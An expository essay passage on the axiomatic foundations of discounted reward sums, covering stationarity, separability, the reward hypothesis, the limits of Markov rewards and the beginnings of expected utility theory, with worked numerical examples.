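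Offering two payments in one option removes this freedom. Suppose an agent can choose between a single payment with a utility f of 10 now and two payments with a utility f of 6 each, one now and one a step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 and utility f, the single payment is worth 10 and the two payments are worth 6 + 5.4 = 11.4, so the agent prefers the two payments. With a discount factor of 0.81 and utility f squared, the single payment is worth 100 and the two payments are worth 36 + 29.16 = 65.16, so the agent prefers the single payment.

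A person can therefore make stationary choices between single payments without giving any evidence that they add rewards over time. An experimenter who offers £100 today or £120 next year also can't work out the person's discount factor without knowing how much more the person values £120 than £100.

### A theorem in AI courses

Students of artificial intelligence often meet a much simpler argument for the sum. In their Berkeley lecture slides, *Markov Decision Processes*, Russell and Song define stationary preferences over reward sequences and state as a theorem that "there is only one way to define utilities", which is the discounted sum with γ between 0 and 1 inclusive. Niekum's University of Massachusetts slides, also called *Markov Decision Processes*, give two ways, additive and discounted. *Sequential decision problems and MDPs* also gives two, and is adapted from slides by Stuart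 Russell, co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

Whether there is one way or two depends only on whether the plain sum is counted separately, since it is the discounted sum with γ = 1. The range given for γ is slightly wrong because it includes 0. At γ = 0, two sequences with the same first reward always tie, however different their later rewards are, which breaks stationarity.

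The larger problem is that stationarity does not imply adding. Here is an example constructed to show this. It is not a published model of anyone's preferences. Let each reward r be a number from 0 to 3, and let the value of an endless sequence be

U(r, rest) = r + b(r) × U(rest), where b(r) = 0.5 + 0.1r.

The function b(r) works like a discount factor that depends on the current reward. It is 0.5 after a reward of 0 and 0.8 after a reward of 3. These preferences are stationary. If two sequences start with the same reward r, their values differ by b(r) times the difference in value between their remaining rewards. Since b(r) is always positive, the sequence with the better remaining rewards is better overall.

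Now compare (3, 0) with (1, 3), each followed by zeros for ever. The first is worth 3, because all its later rewards are zero. The second is worth 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, so (3, 0) is better.

If both sequences continue with threes forever, the one that starts (1, 3) becomes better. An endless run of threes is worth 15, since 3 + 0.8 × 15 = 15. A 0 followed by endless threes is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. The sequence that starts (3, 0) is therefore worth 3 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 9, and the one that starts (1, 3) is worth 1 + 0.6 × 15 = 10.

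No discounted sum can reverse the order of the two sequences, because they are identical from the third step onwards and those steps add the same amount to both totals.

The example also satisfies the rest of Koopmans's five postulates. Its value changes smoothly, the first step matters, a higher first reward is always better, and values run from 0 to 15. The example fails only initial-tradeoff independence.

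These preferences are not especially odd, either. Suppose r is the food an animal finds in a day, and b(r) is its chance of surviving until the next day. U is then the total food it can expect to eat in its life. When food will be plentiful later, being alive on the third day matters more, and (1, 3) gives the better chance of that (0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, against 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%).

Economists have known about such preferences for decades. Becker and Boyd describe a utility function, due to Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes, in which consuming more today makes the person discount the future more heavily. Epstein (1983) used a stationarity postulate to derive a family of such functions for choices that involve chance. Economists wanted such functions partly because constant discounting gives implausible results in models of whole economies. If households discount at different constant rates, the most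 patient one eventually owns all the capital, and the others spend their wages paying off their debts to it.

The axioms support adding up some value for each step, but this value need not be the reward originally specified, a point the course theorem also omits. Suppose an agent adds up the square roots of its rewards. Its preferences are stationary and strongly separable, but without discounting it prefers (4, 4) to (9, 0), because the square roots total 4 and 3, even though the rewards total 8 and 9. A designer who chooses the rewards can use the square roots instead, but someone whose rewards are already fixed as sums of money cannot.

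A lecturer may state the conditions missing from the slides aloud, but a student who remembers only the theorem will believe that anyone who rejects adding must also reject stationarity. Dynamic programming doesn't need the stronger claim either. For the animal, Bellman's equation becomes V(s) = max over a of [r + b(r) E V(s′)], and we can solve it backwards as before.

### Why anyone would want stationarity

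The usual argument for stationarity is that it prevents conflict with one's future self. In an example from *Separability*, someone prefers 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, but 11 units in five days to 10 in four. If they still have these preferences on the fourth day, they will want to take the 10 units instead of waiting for the 11 as planned. *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* notes that governments use constant-rate discounting for decisions from climate policy to the choice of materials for dams, so the strength of this argument has practical consequences.

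It is a good argument against that pattern of impatience, but it doesn't establish stationarity in general. The chapter also describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. They prefer wine to no wine on the first day of a sequence, but the reverse if a day with wine comes before it. This breaks stationarity without causing conflict between their earlier and later preferences. On Monday they want wine on Friday only if they have none on Thursday, and they still want this when Friday comes, because they apply the same rule to the same facts.

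### Meals, habits and variety

The wine drinker also breaks separability, as do many people with ordinary tastes. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, separability means that someone's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight cannot depend on where they ate last night or will eat tomorrow. But a person who likes variety will choose Thai between two Italian evenings and Italian between two Thai ones. Habit has the opposite effect, so someone may want coffee after four mornings of coffee but tea after four mornings of tea. Koopmans acknowledged this difficulty, writing of his independence assumption that "one cannot claim a high degree of realism".

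Becker and Boyd report a related objection from the economist John Hicks. He argued that how much someone would give up now for more consumption in year 10 should depend on what they expect to consume in years 9 and 11, because people like to avoid sudden swings. In a discounted sum, consumption in those neighbouring years doesn't affect the trade-off.

Separability over time looks similar to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, but the reason that axiom is plausible doesn't apply to it. Only one of a gamble's possible outcomes ever happens, so a dinner someone misses can't spoil the one they get. Over time, they eat both dinners, and last night's can easily affect tonight's.

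Separability can hold even when one day affects the next. Suppose a glass of wine gives 5 units of pleasure tonight and reduces tomorrow's pleasure by 2, whatever else happens tomorrow. We can count the glass as worth 3 and keep adding. A large lunch is different if it makes a good dinner less enjoyable but would not affect a sandwich eaten instead. The loss then depends on both meals, so we cannot assign it to lunch alone.

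A defender of adding can reply that if pleasure is what matters, we should add amounts of pleasure instead of meals. A second Italian dinner then adds less to the sum, and so does a dinner after a big lunch. This answers most of the food examples. But Frederick and colleagues distinguish a further assumption, that only the discounted total of these amounts matters and their pattern over time does not. Someone who prefers a steady level of pleasure to a fluctuating one with the same total rejects that assumption, however accurately we measure the pleasure.

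### The shape of a life

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman gives the best-known case of this kind, a comparison of two imagined lives. One begins with deprivation and struggle and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. We can match every moment of one life with an equally good moment of the other, so the totals are equal. Velleman thinks that most people would still prefer the first life, and that the two need not be equally good, because one is a story of improvement and the other a story of decline.

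The comparison counts against the plain sum but not, by itself, against separability. A life with well-being levels 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 and a life with the same levels in reverse both total 45, but a discount factor slightly above 1, or any weights that rise with age, would rank the improving life higher. A defender of adding could therefore say that well-being counts for more later in life.

To refute separability, we need a preference that no such weights can reproduce. Suppose someone adds up the levels and gives a bonus to any life that never gets worse. They prefer (2, 4, 6, 8) to (2, 6, 4, 8), because only the first earns the bonus. They are indifferent between (8, 4, 6, 2) and (8, 6, 4, 2), because neither earns it. Changing the middle from (6, 4) to (4, 6) therefore improves a life that begins at 2 and ends at 8, but makes no difference to one that begins at 8 and ends at 2. If it is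 reasonable to care about the shape of a life in this way, adding is wrong even when we know exactly how good every moment is.

Two lives can also have different stories but the same levels. Suppose two people each lose a business at 30 and prosper at 50, and their lives are equally good at every age. One prospers by using what the failure taught them, and the other wins a lottery. Anyone who thinks the first life is better overall has to reject every rule that depends only on the sequence of levels, including the sum, the maximum and the median.

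In reply, another work called *Well-Being and Time* defends judging a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad. On this view, no period of life inherently counts for less than another, and narrative matters only when it affects experience. An improving life usually contains more hope and a declining one more regret, so when we imagine the two lives, we may fail to keep the moments equal as Velleman asks, and prefer the life that would feel better. This explains the intuition without abandoning the sum, but it doesn't show that the intuition is mistaken. Someone can include hope and regret in the well-being of each moment and still prefer the improving life without contradiction.

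### Describing the steps differently

A more general reply is that if the value of a step seems to depend on what came before, we have not described the step fully. The philosopher John Broome is well known for defending this reply. *Separability* treats the wine drinker in a similar way, recording both whether the person has wine and whether they had it the day before. With this fuller description, we can add the daily values again. Suppose wine is worth 5 after a day without it and 1 after a day with it, and a day without wine is worth 2. A week that follows a dry day and has wine on days 2, 4 and 5 is then worth 2 + 5 + 2 + 5 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 19.

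The chapter suggests that this may be more than a trick, because the items in a list are supposed to cover everything the person cares about for its own sake. If someone wants steady pleasure, a list of daily pleasures leaves out the steadiness. A failure of separability can therefore be a sign that the list is incomplete. We could treat Velleman's example in the same way by scoring "success after failure" higher than success alone.

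The wine drinker's new description still implies that wine two days ago makes no difference to what wine is worth today, which we could find to be false. But each time we find such an effect, we can add another day to the description. To account for the shape of a whole life, we may have to include the entire past in every step. Separability then becomes impossible to violate, because to test it we have to change Tuesday while keeping Wednesday fixed, and we cannot do this if the description of Wednesday includes everything that happened on Tuesday. Bowling and colleagues showed that rewards that may depend on the whole history can add up to any scoring of histories, so saying that someone maximises a sum of such rewards tells us nothing about what they prefer.

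The reply also undermines the theorems it is meant to protect. Debreu's theorem applies when any item can appear at any position and the person can rank every combination. Under the new description, some combinations are impossible, because "wine after wine" cannot follow a day without wine. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out, while discussing Koopmans's boundedness postulate, that Debreu's theorem and similar results may no longer apply when combinations are removed. We would have to ask the wine drinker to rank weeks that could never happen, or find another proof.

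Longer descriptions also remove the practical advantage of adding, because each remembered day doubles the number of states. After twenty days, there are as many possible pasts as there were sequences in the twenty-step problem, where we used dynamic programming to avoid checking every sequence.

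## The reward hypothesis and the axioms behind it

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. Koopmans asked when preferences between fixed sequences can be represented by a discounted sum. Sutton's claim is much wider, because it covers chance, agents that influence what happens next, and every goal anyone might have.

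Bowling and colleagues combine the reward hypothesis with a definition by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If the hypothesis is true, a program that could maximise any sum of rewards could achieve any goal, so solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made the related proposal that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. This is a claim about where abilities come from, which the reward hypothesis doesn't address. Someone could agree that a reward expresses the goal of winning at chess and still doubt that maximising rewards would teach a machine to hold a conversation. Peter Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*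 that an agent with several conflicting aims needs a separate reward for each, and that a machine maximising a single number would be too likely to behave unsafely.

### What it takes to express a goal

If a goal is just a particular way of behaving, with one right action in each state, the reward hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that we can give a reward of +1 when the agent takes the right action and −1 otherwise. But a designer who already knows the right action in every state has little use for an agent that learns.

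Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mostly use a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies in the order the designer would. Their reason is that the agent rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Suppose the designer of a warehouse robot ranks fast, careful work first, slow, careful work second and fast, careless work last. A reward that swaps the last two does no harm if the robot learns perfectly, but otherwise the robot may learn to work carelessly and break things.

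### Pitis's cliff

Pitis gives an example in which a constant discount factor produces a mistake of this kind. An agent walks along the side of a cliff for ever, on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down from the high path to the middle one, and from the middle path to the low one, but it can't climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path for ever | 100 |
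| Stay on the high path for ever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path for ever | 0 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, walk one step, then jump | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| Start on the high path, walk one step, then jump twice | 60 |

Nothing here looks irrational. The low path is best, and on either of the other paths, waiting one step before heading for it loses 10.

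Suppose that the reward for each step depends only on the agent's path and on whether it walks or jumps, and that the discount factor γ is constant and below 1. On the middle path, walking one step before following the plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 70γ, which is 10 − 10γ lower. The total from repeating a step for ever is its reward divided by 1 − γ. Staying on the middle path must therefore be worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high path, whereas the designer wanted it to be worth 50 less. With γ = 0.9, the totals are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high one.

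A constant discount factor fails here because it makes the utility lost by waiting one step determine the utility lost by waiting for ever. In Pitis's full version of the example, each step on the high path loses half as much utility as the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5). On the middle path, the loss shrinks by only an eighth each time. Discount factors of 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path reproduce all the utilities. A step along the high path then has a reward of 25, so waiting once has a utility of 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and staying for ever has a utility of 25 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 50.

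Pitis derives this more flexible formula from seven axioms. Four are the axioms of expected utility theory. The others require that the agent's preferences don't depend on what a policy would do in situations it never reaches, that the agent ranks plans for the next step onwards the same way before and after acting, and that the distant future matters less and less. The value of a plan is then the reward for the current step plus the expected value of the rest of the plan, multiplied by a factor that depends on the current state and action.

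The factor can exceed 1, as in one variant of the cliff. Staying on the high path has a factor of 1.2, but half the time the agent trips and slides down to the middle path, then jumps to the low one. The value of this plan is U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives U = 182.5. An endless walk along the high path would have an infinite total, but it has probability zero.

The model with Markov rewards and a constant discount factor is usually called a Markov decision process, or MDP. Pitis remarked in 2019 that no study, including his own, had justified the MDP directly from axioms as a model of general rationality. But for any constant discount factor γ below 1, he constructs rewards that make the agent's best policy optimal and give it the right value. In the cliff example, such an agent still heads for the low path. It goes wrong only in ranking inferior plans, so the harm depends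 on how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached nearly the same formula by adding one axiom, which they call memorylessness, to the four axioms of expected utility theory. It requires that putting the same beginning before two gambles over what happens next doesn't change their ranking. This is close to Koopmans's stationarity, but it applies to gambles as well as to sequences known with certainty.

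The value of a step t followed by a history h is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and m(t) is a positive number that multiplies everything after it. To see why, fix the step t. The four axioms give every history a utility in which only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. By memorylessness, u(h) and u(t·h) rank all gambles over what follows in the same way, so they can differ only in their unit and zero point. The change of unit is m(t) and the change of zero is r(t).

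The food-gathering animal in the previous section has preferences of this form, where r is the day's food and m is the animal's chance of surviving until the next day.

Memorylessness also allows the better option at each stage to add up to a worse sequence. Suppose that in the morning the animal can choose between a feast worth 2, which it has a 10% chance of surviving, and a safe meal worth 1. In the afternoon, if it is still alive, it can get either 10 or 5. Taken alone, the feast is better than the meal, and 10 is better than 5 whatever happened in the morning. But the feast followed by 10 is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the safe meal followed by 5 is worth 1 + 5 = 6.

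To rule this out, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, which makes m(t) equal to 1 at every step and so gives the plain sum. Discounting can then enter only through the chance that the run ends. They concede that additivity is "somewhat difficult to interpret", and suggest checking one of its consequences, that an agent can improve each part of a run without considering the others. A still stronger axiom applies when only the start and end of a run matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics.

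Their proofs also avoid the problem of impossible combinations of steps that arises in Debreu's theorem, because they use only gambles between runs whose steps fit together.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues express a goal as preferences over gambles between finite histories, where a history lists everything the agent has observed and done. They do not assume that the environment is Markov. They add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the four axioms of expected utility theory. It requires that adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1.

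We can't work out how much better one outcome is than another from a ranking alone, but we can from preferences between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a coin toss over A and D and a coin toss over B and C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so A exceeds B in utility by as much as C exceeds D. By changing the odds, we can also establish that one difference is half or a third of another.

The fifth axiom uses this method. For every step t and all A and B, the agent has to be indifferent between two gambles:

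- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are coin tosses. Suppose someone is equally likely to get a week's holiday or a week of dull work, and would have to queue for a day before one of the two. The axiom requires that person not to care whether the queue comes before the holiday or before the work.

The formula for the value of a history follows in three lines. Let ε be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. Writing γ for γ(t), and taking A to be a history h and B to be ε:

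(1) [1/(1+γ)] (t·h) + [γ/(1+γ)] ε ~ [1/(1+γ)] t + [γ/(1+γ)] h

(2) u(t·h) + γu(ε) = u(t) + γu(h)

(3) u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The sign ~ in line 1 means the agent is indifferent between the two sides. Line 2 replaces each gamble with its expected utility and multiplies both sides by 1 + γ. Line 3 uses u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t). Applying line 3 repeatedly to a three-step history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum whose discount factor can change from step to step.

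Conversely, any such sum satisfies all five axioms. The preferences determine γ(t) and, apart from the choice of unit, the rewards. If γ(t) could be any positive number, the fifth axiom would amount to memorylessness, a condition that doesn't involve γ. This partly answers the suspicion that the axiom merely restates the formula.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough to give a summed reward, because the reward at each step can be the change in the history's score. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened, which Bowling and colleagues note may be impossible for any agent or observer with limited resources. The substantial part of the hypothesis is therefore that a Markov reward is enough, and the fifth axiom ensures this.

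Bowling and colleagues also have to extend preferences over finite histories to policies that run for ever. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, the histories it has produced by each step are at least as good as the other's. Suppose one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and another earns 0.5 once and then nothing. Without discounting, the first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0, while the second's stays at 0.5. Neither total stays above the other, so the rule can't rank the two policies, even though the agent can rank any two finite histories.

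In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this rule a natural view but "just one choice". (Abel also co-authored the theorem.) They compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to what the words mean. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, since doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged. They expect researchers to find many other reasonable ways to connect rewards to preferences, and a theorem based on another connection could set different limits on what rewards can express.

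### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) look for counterexamples to the reward hypothesis. In their set-up, a designer has a task in mind and tries to write a reward function that will get an agent to do it. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward.

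One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. A cleaning robot, for instance, might alternate between a kitchen and a hall, carrying a red cloth and a blue cloth. For hygiene, it should always use one cloth in the kitchen and the other in the hall, but it doesn't matter which cloth goes with which room.

Suppose the reward depends only on the room and the cloth. The discounted return of each policy is the value of what it does in the kitchen plus the value of what it does in the hall:

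| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red in the kitchen, blue in the hall | K(red) + H(blue) | Yes |
| Blue in the kitchen, red in the hall | K(blue) + H(red) | Yes |
| Red in both | K(red) + H(red) | No |
| Blue in both | K(blue) + H(blue) | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to K(red) + K(blue) + H(red) + H(blue), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Because the totals are equal whatever the rewards and discount factor, the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. The same problem arises when the task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, and any direction is acceptable.

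Two rewards can express this task, although a single reward can't. The robot could receive one reward for using the red cloth and another for using the blue, and we could accept any policy that earns some of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses the same two-state task to show why a designer might want more than one reward.

Abel and colleagues also wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Counterexamples are therefore not rare among random tasks, but the experiment doesn't measure how often designers meet them in practice, because real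 goals aren't chosen at random.

A designer may also fail because they don't know which environment the agent will work in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Several aims, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate study three families of tasks that people often want machines to do. In the first, the agent has several rewards, such as speed and safety, and the designer has a rule for combining the expected return from each. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards gives the same ranking. They compare this result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

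Suppose a drone delivers one parcel a day for ten days, either to a northern village or to a southern one, and the designer scores a policy by the expected number of parcels for the village that gets fewer on average. Always flying north or always flying south scores 0, while choosing a village at random each day scores 5. But if a northern delivery earns a reward of n and a southern one earns s, the three policies have expected returns of 10n, 10s and 5n + 5s. The random policy's return is halfway between the other two, so no choice of n and s can make it higher than both.

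The second family involves caution about risk. Skalse and Abate observe that we might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually express this by applying a curve that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, while the gamble's average square root is about 1.66. We can't get the same effect from new Markov rewards that add up to the square root of the old total, because each new reward would depend on how much had been earned before it. Ignoring discounting, an old reward of 4 raises the square root from 0 to 2 if it comes first, but only from 2.24 to 3 if it comes after a reward of 5. The new reward would have to be 2 in the first case and 0.76 in the second.

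The problem doesn't arise for an agent that adds up the square roots of its separate rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs the same way have returns that differ only in their unit and zero point. This rules out all the standard formulas for risk aversion. They allow exceptions in particular environments, such as a branching tree, where only one route leads to each state and the past can therefore be inferred from the state.

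Their last family contains instructions about what is possible, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent must avoid places from which it couldn't return, even if it never actually goes back. In a known environment, the designer can list those places and attach a penalty to each. But no single ordinary reward can express such an instruction in every environment, because the agent may be able to return from a given place in one environment but not in another. Reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unmapped environments, so having to make the list defeats much of its purpose.

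These results limit only what a designer can achieve by writing one Markov reward and maximising its expected discounted sum. They don't rule out learning the tasks in other ways, and Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for some tasks in each family.

### Goals that break the axioms

We can now ask whether someone with a sensible goal could break each of the five axioms.

Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a designer wants a machine to advise on prison sentences and cares about both justice and mercy. One sentence may be more just and another more merciful, and the designer may be unable to say which is better. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent designer would prefer either sentence if it were made slightly more merciful, and often that change wouldn't be enough to decide between them. The machine still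 has to recommend something, but being forced to choose doesn't make one option better.

Transitivity fails under a rule many committees would find natural, that of picking whichever route is better on at least two of three criteria. Suppose routes are scored on speed, quiet and energy use, where higher is better, and X gets 3, 2, 1; Y gets 2, 1, 3; and Z gets 1, 3, 2. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Most people who noticed the cycle would probably drop the rule, so this is a weaker objection than the one about justice and mercy.

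The drone designer's preferences violate the independence axiom. The designer considers always flying north and always flying south equally good, so the axiom requires a random mixture of the two to be just as good, but the designer prefers the mixture. Economists have argued over this axiom for decades, mostly about gambles with money.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hard limits break this requirement. Suppose a taxi company wants as much profit as possible, provided that its taxis are not late on average. Plan A makes £100 and is on time, plan B makes £50 and is on time, and plan C makes nothing and is ten minutes late. A is better than B, but a gamble between A and C with even a one-in-a-million chance of C is late on average, which is forbidden and therefore worse than B. So no gamble between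 A and C is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues analyse such constraints and find that they can break both continuity and independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for a related case, in which an agent ranks its aims in strict order of priority.

The cleaning robot breaks the fifth axiom. Blue in the hall is better than red if the kitchen step was red, but worse if it was blue. Under the axiom, each kitchen step multiplies the difference between the two hall steps by a non-negative number, so the difference can't be positive after one kitchen step and negative after the other.

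The axioms used by Pitis and by Bowling and colleagues also rest on the assumption that two policies are equally good if they differ only in states the agent never reaches. A careful designer might reject this. The designer of a power station's controller, for example, may care what it would do in a flood that the model treats as impossible, because the model could be wrong.

### Enlarging the state

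The main reply to the cleaning robot example is that the state leaves something out. If the state records the last cloth as well as the room, we can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot changes cloths. The robot can start with either cloth, and afterwards it gets the most reward by switching every time, as we wanted. The reward is now Markov, and Bellman's equation applies. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that solves the original example with a similar construction.

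The robot now has five states instead of two, one for the start in the kitchen before it has used a cloth and four for the combinations of room and last cloth used. With two actions in each state, it has to learn about ten state-action pairs instead of four. For the task of always moving in the same direction, a grid of 100 cells needs about 400 states, because each state must also record which of the four directions the agent chose first.

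Choosing carefully what the agent records can limit the number of extra states. For the earlier aim of maximising the chance of a total of at least 10, with rewards that are non-negative whole numbers, the agent needs only its total so far, not its whole history, and it can stop counting at 10. This multiplies the number of states by 11. The agent then receives a new reward of 1 when the total reaches 10, so the expected sum of new rewards equals the probability of success. Abel and Ho point to 2025 work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and others that uses a running stock in a similar way, for goals such as keeping a total within a certain range.

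In Pitis's general method, two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences about everything that could follow. This records only as much of the past as the preferences require, but the number of states may still be infinite. For example, an agent that should turn left exactly as often as it turns right needs a count with no upper limit. Abel and colleagues give the rapid growth in the number of possible histories as one reason to study Markov rewards.

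Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does, so the designer could keep the record instead of the robot. But if the robot sees only which room it is in, the red cloth will earn it a reward in the hall on some visits and nothing on others, for no reason it can detect. To learn the task, the robot also needs to remember which cloth it used last.

Some critics would abandon rewards rather than keep repairing them. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for "eliminating the reward function" and planning directly from goals, constraints and a model of the world. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on very long problems where rewards are rare, such as the adventure game *Zelda*, because nobody knows how to split Bellman's equation for such problems into a hierarchy of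 smaller ones. Like the original case for summed rewards, this argument against them is based on convenience.

Enlarging the state also can't fix every violation of the axioms. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a penalty for variance, which measures how much an agent's total reward varies from run to run. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to take 0 or 1. Suppose we score each policy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Taking the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. The best policy's choice depends on the first reward, so no Markov reward on the original states can make it the only best policy.

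Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state overcomes it. If the state records the first reward, we can reward the agent for taking the opposite. But the penalty also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed total of 1. If we mix each equally with a guaranteed total of 1, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2 and scores 0.75, while the second is unchanged and still scores 1. A larger state can make the right policy optimal, but no sum of rewards can match how the penalty ranks all gambles.

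The drone's designer faces the same limit. If the designer cares about the parcels actually delivered, the state can record how many each village has received, and the drone can get a final reward equal to the smaller number. Alternating between the villages then earns 5, and tossing one coin to decide where all ten parcels go earns 0. But if the designer cares about the expected number of parcels for each village, the single coin toss is as good as alternating, because both give each village an expected 5. Whatever the state records, the expected sum of rewards for the coin toss is halfway between the sums for sending everything north and sending everything south, so it cannot be higher than both.

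## Averaging over chance: expected utility and the evidence against it

The derivations of summed rewards in the previous section start from the four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. These axioms are also the usual justification for ranking uncertain prospects by their average utility. Economists came to accept them around 1950, and since then researchers have repeatedly found people who violate them.

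A simpler argument for averaging comes from repetition. Suppose a policy returns 0 or 20 on the toss of a fair coin. Over 1,000 runs, its total will almost certainly be between 9,000 and 11,000, so it does about as well as a policy that returns 10 every time. This is a good reason to use averages when a program plays the same game thousands of times and its designer cares about the total. It gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to have a risky operation, because they would have it only once.

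The argument also works only if the results of separate runs are added together. Suppose each toss of a coin either raises a gambler's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The average change is a gain of 5% per toss. But a gambler who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth, and over a long series of tosses almost everyone loses nearly all their money.

### Bernoulli and the value of money

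In the early eighteenth century, mathematicians valued a gamble at the average amount of money it would pay. The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed a problem that made this rule look absurd. In its best-known version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 ducat for heads on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to the average (1/2 × 1, 1/4 × 2, 1/8 × 4, and so on), so the average is infinite. But Nicolas's cousin Daniel observed that any reasonable person would gladly sell a turn at this game for 20 ducats.

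Daniel Bernoulli's solution, published in 1738, was to average the utility of money instead of the money itself. He assumed that a small gain adds to someone's satisfaction in inverse proportion to what they already own, so a ducat adds ten times as much satisfaction for a person with 100 ducats as for a person with 1,000. Utility is then the logarithm of wealth. On this assumption, the game is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, and about 6 to someone with 1,000.

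Bernoulli also imagined a poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. The formula supports both judgements. To someone with 1,000 ducats, the ticket is as good as a certain gain of √(1,000 × 21,000) − 1,000, or about 3,580 ducats. To someone with 100,000, it is as good as a certain gain of about 9,540.

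Bernoulli gave reasons for replacing money with its utility, but he took the averaging step from the existing rule for money without justifying it separately. If the poor man had ranked gambles by their worst outcome, Bernoulli would have had no argument that this was a mistake.

### How independence produces an average

By the 1940s, economists had largely given up numerical utility. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that they had rewritten their theory in terms of preferences, which rank options without measuring the distances between them. Rankings alone can't be averaged. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reintroduced numerical utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a proof of their theorem in the second edition in 1947. In its modern form, the theorem states that preferences between gambles obey the four axioms exactly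 when we can give each outcome a utility so that the preferred gamble always has the higher average utility. Only the unit and the zero point of these utilities are arbitrary.

An example shows where the average comes from. Suppose someone looking for work ranks a permanent post first, a one-year contract second and no job last. By continuity, some chance of the permanent post, with no job otherwise, is exactly as good to them as the contract. Suppose that chance is 70%. We then give the permanent post a utility of 1, no job a utility of 0 and the contract a utility of 0.7.

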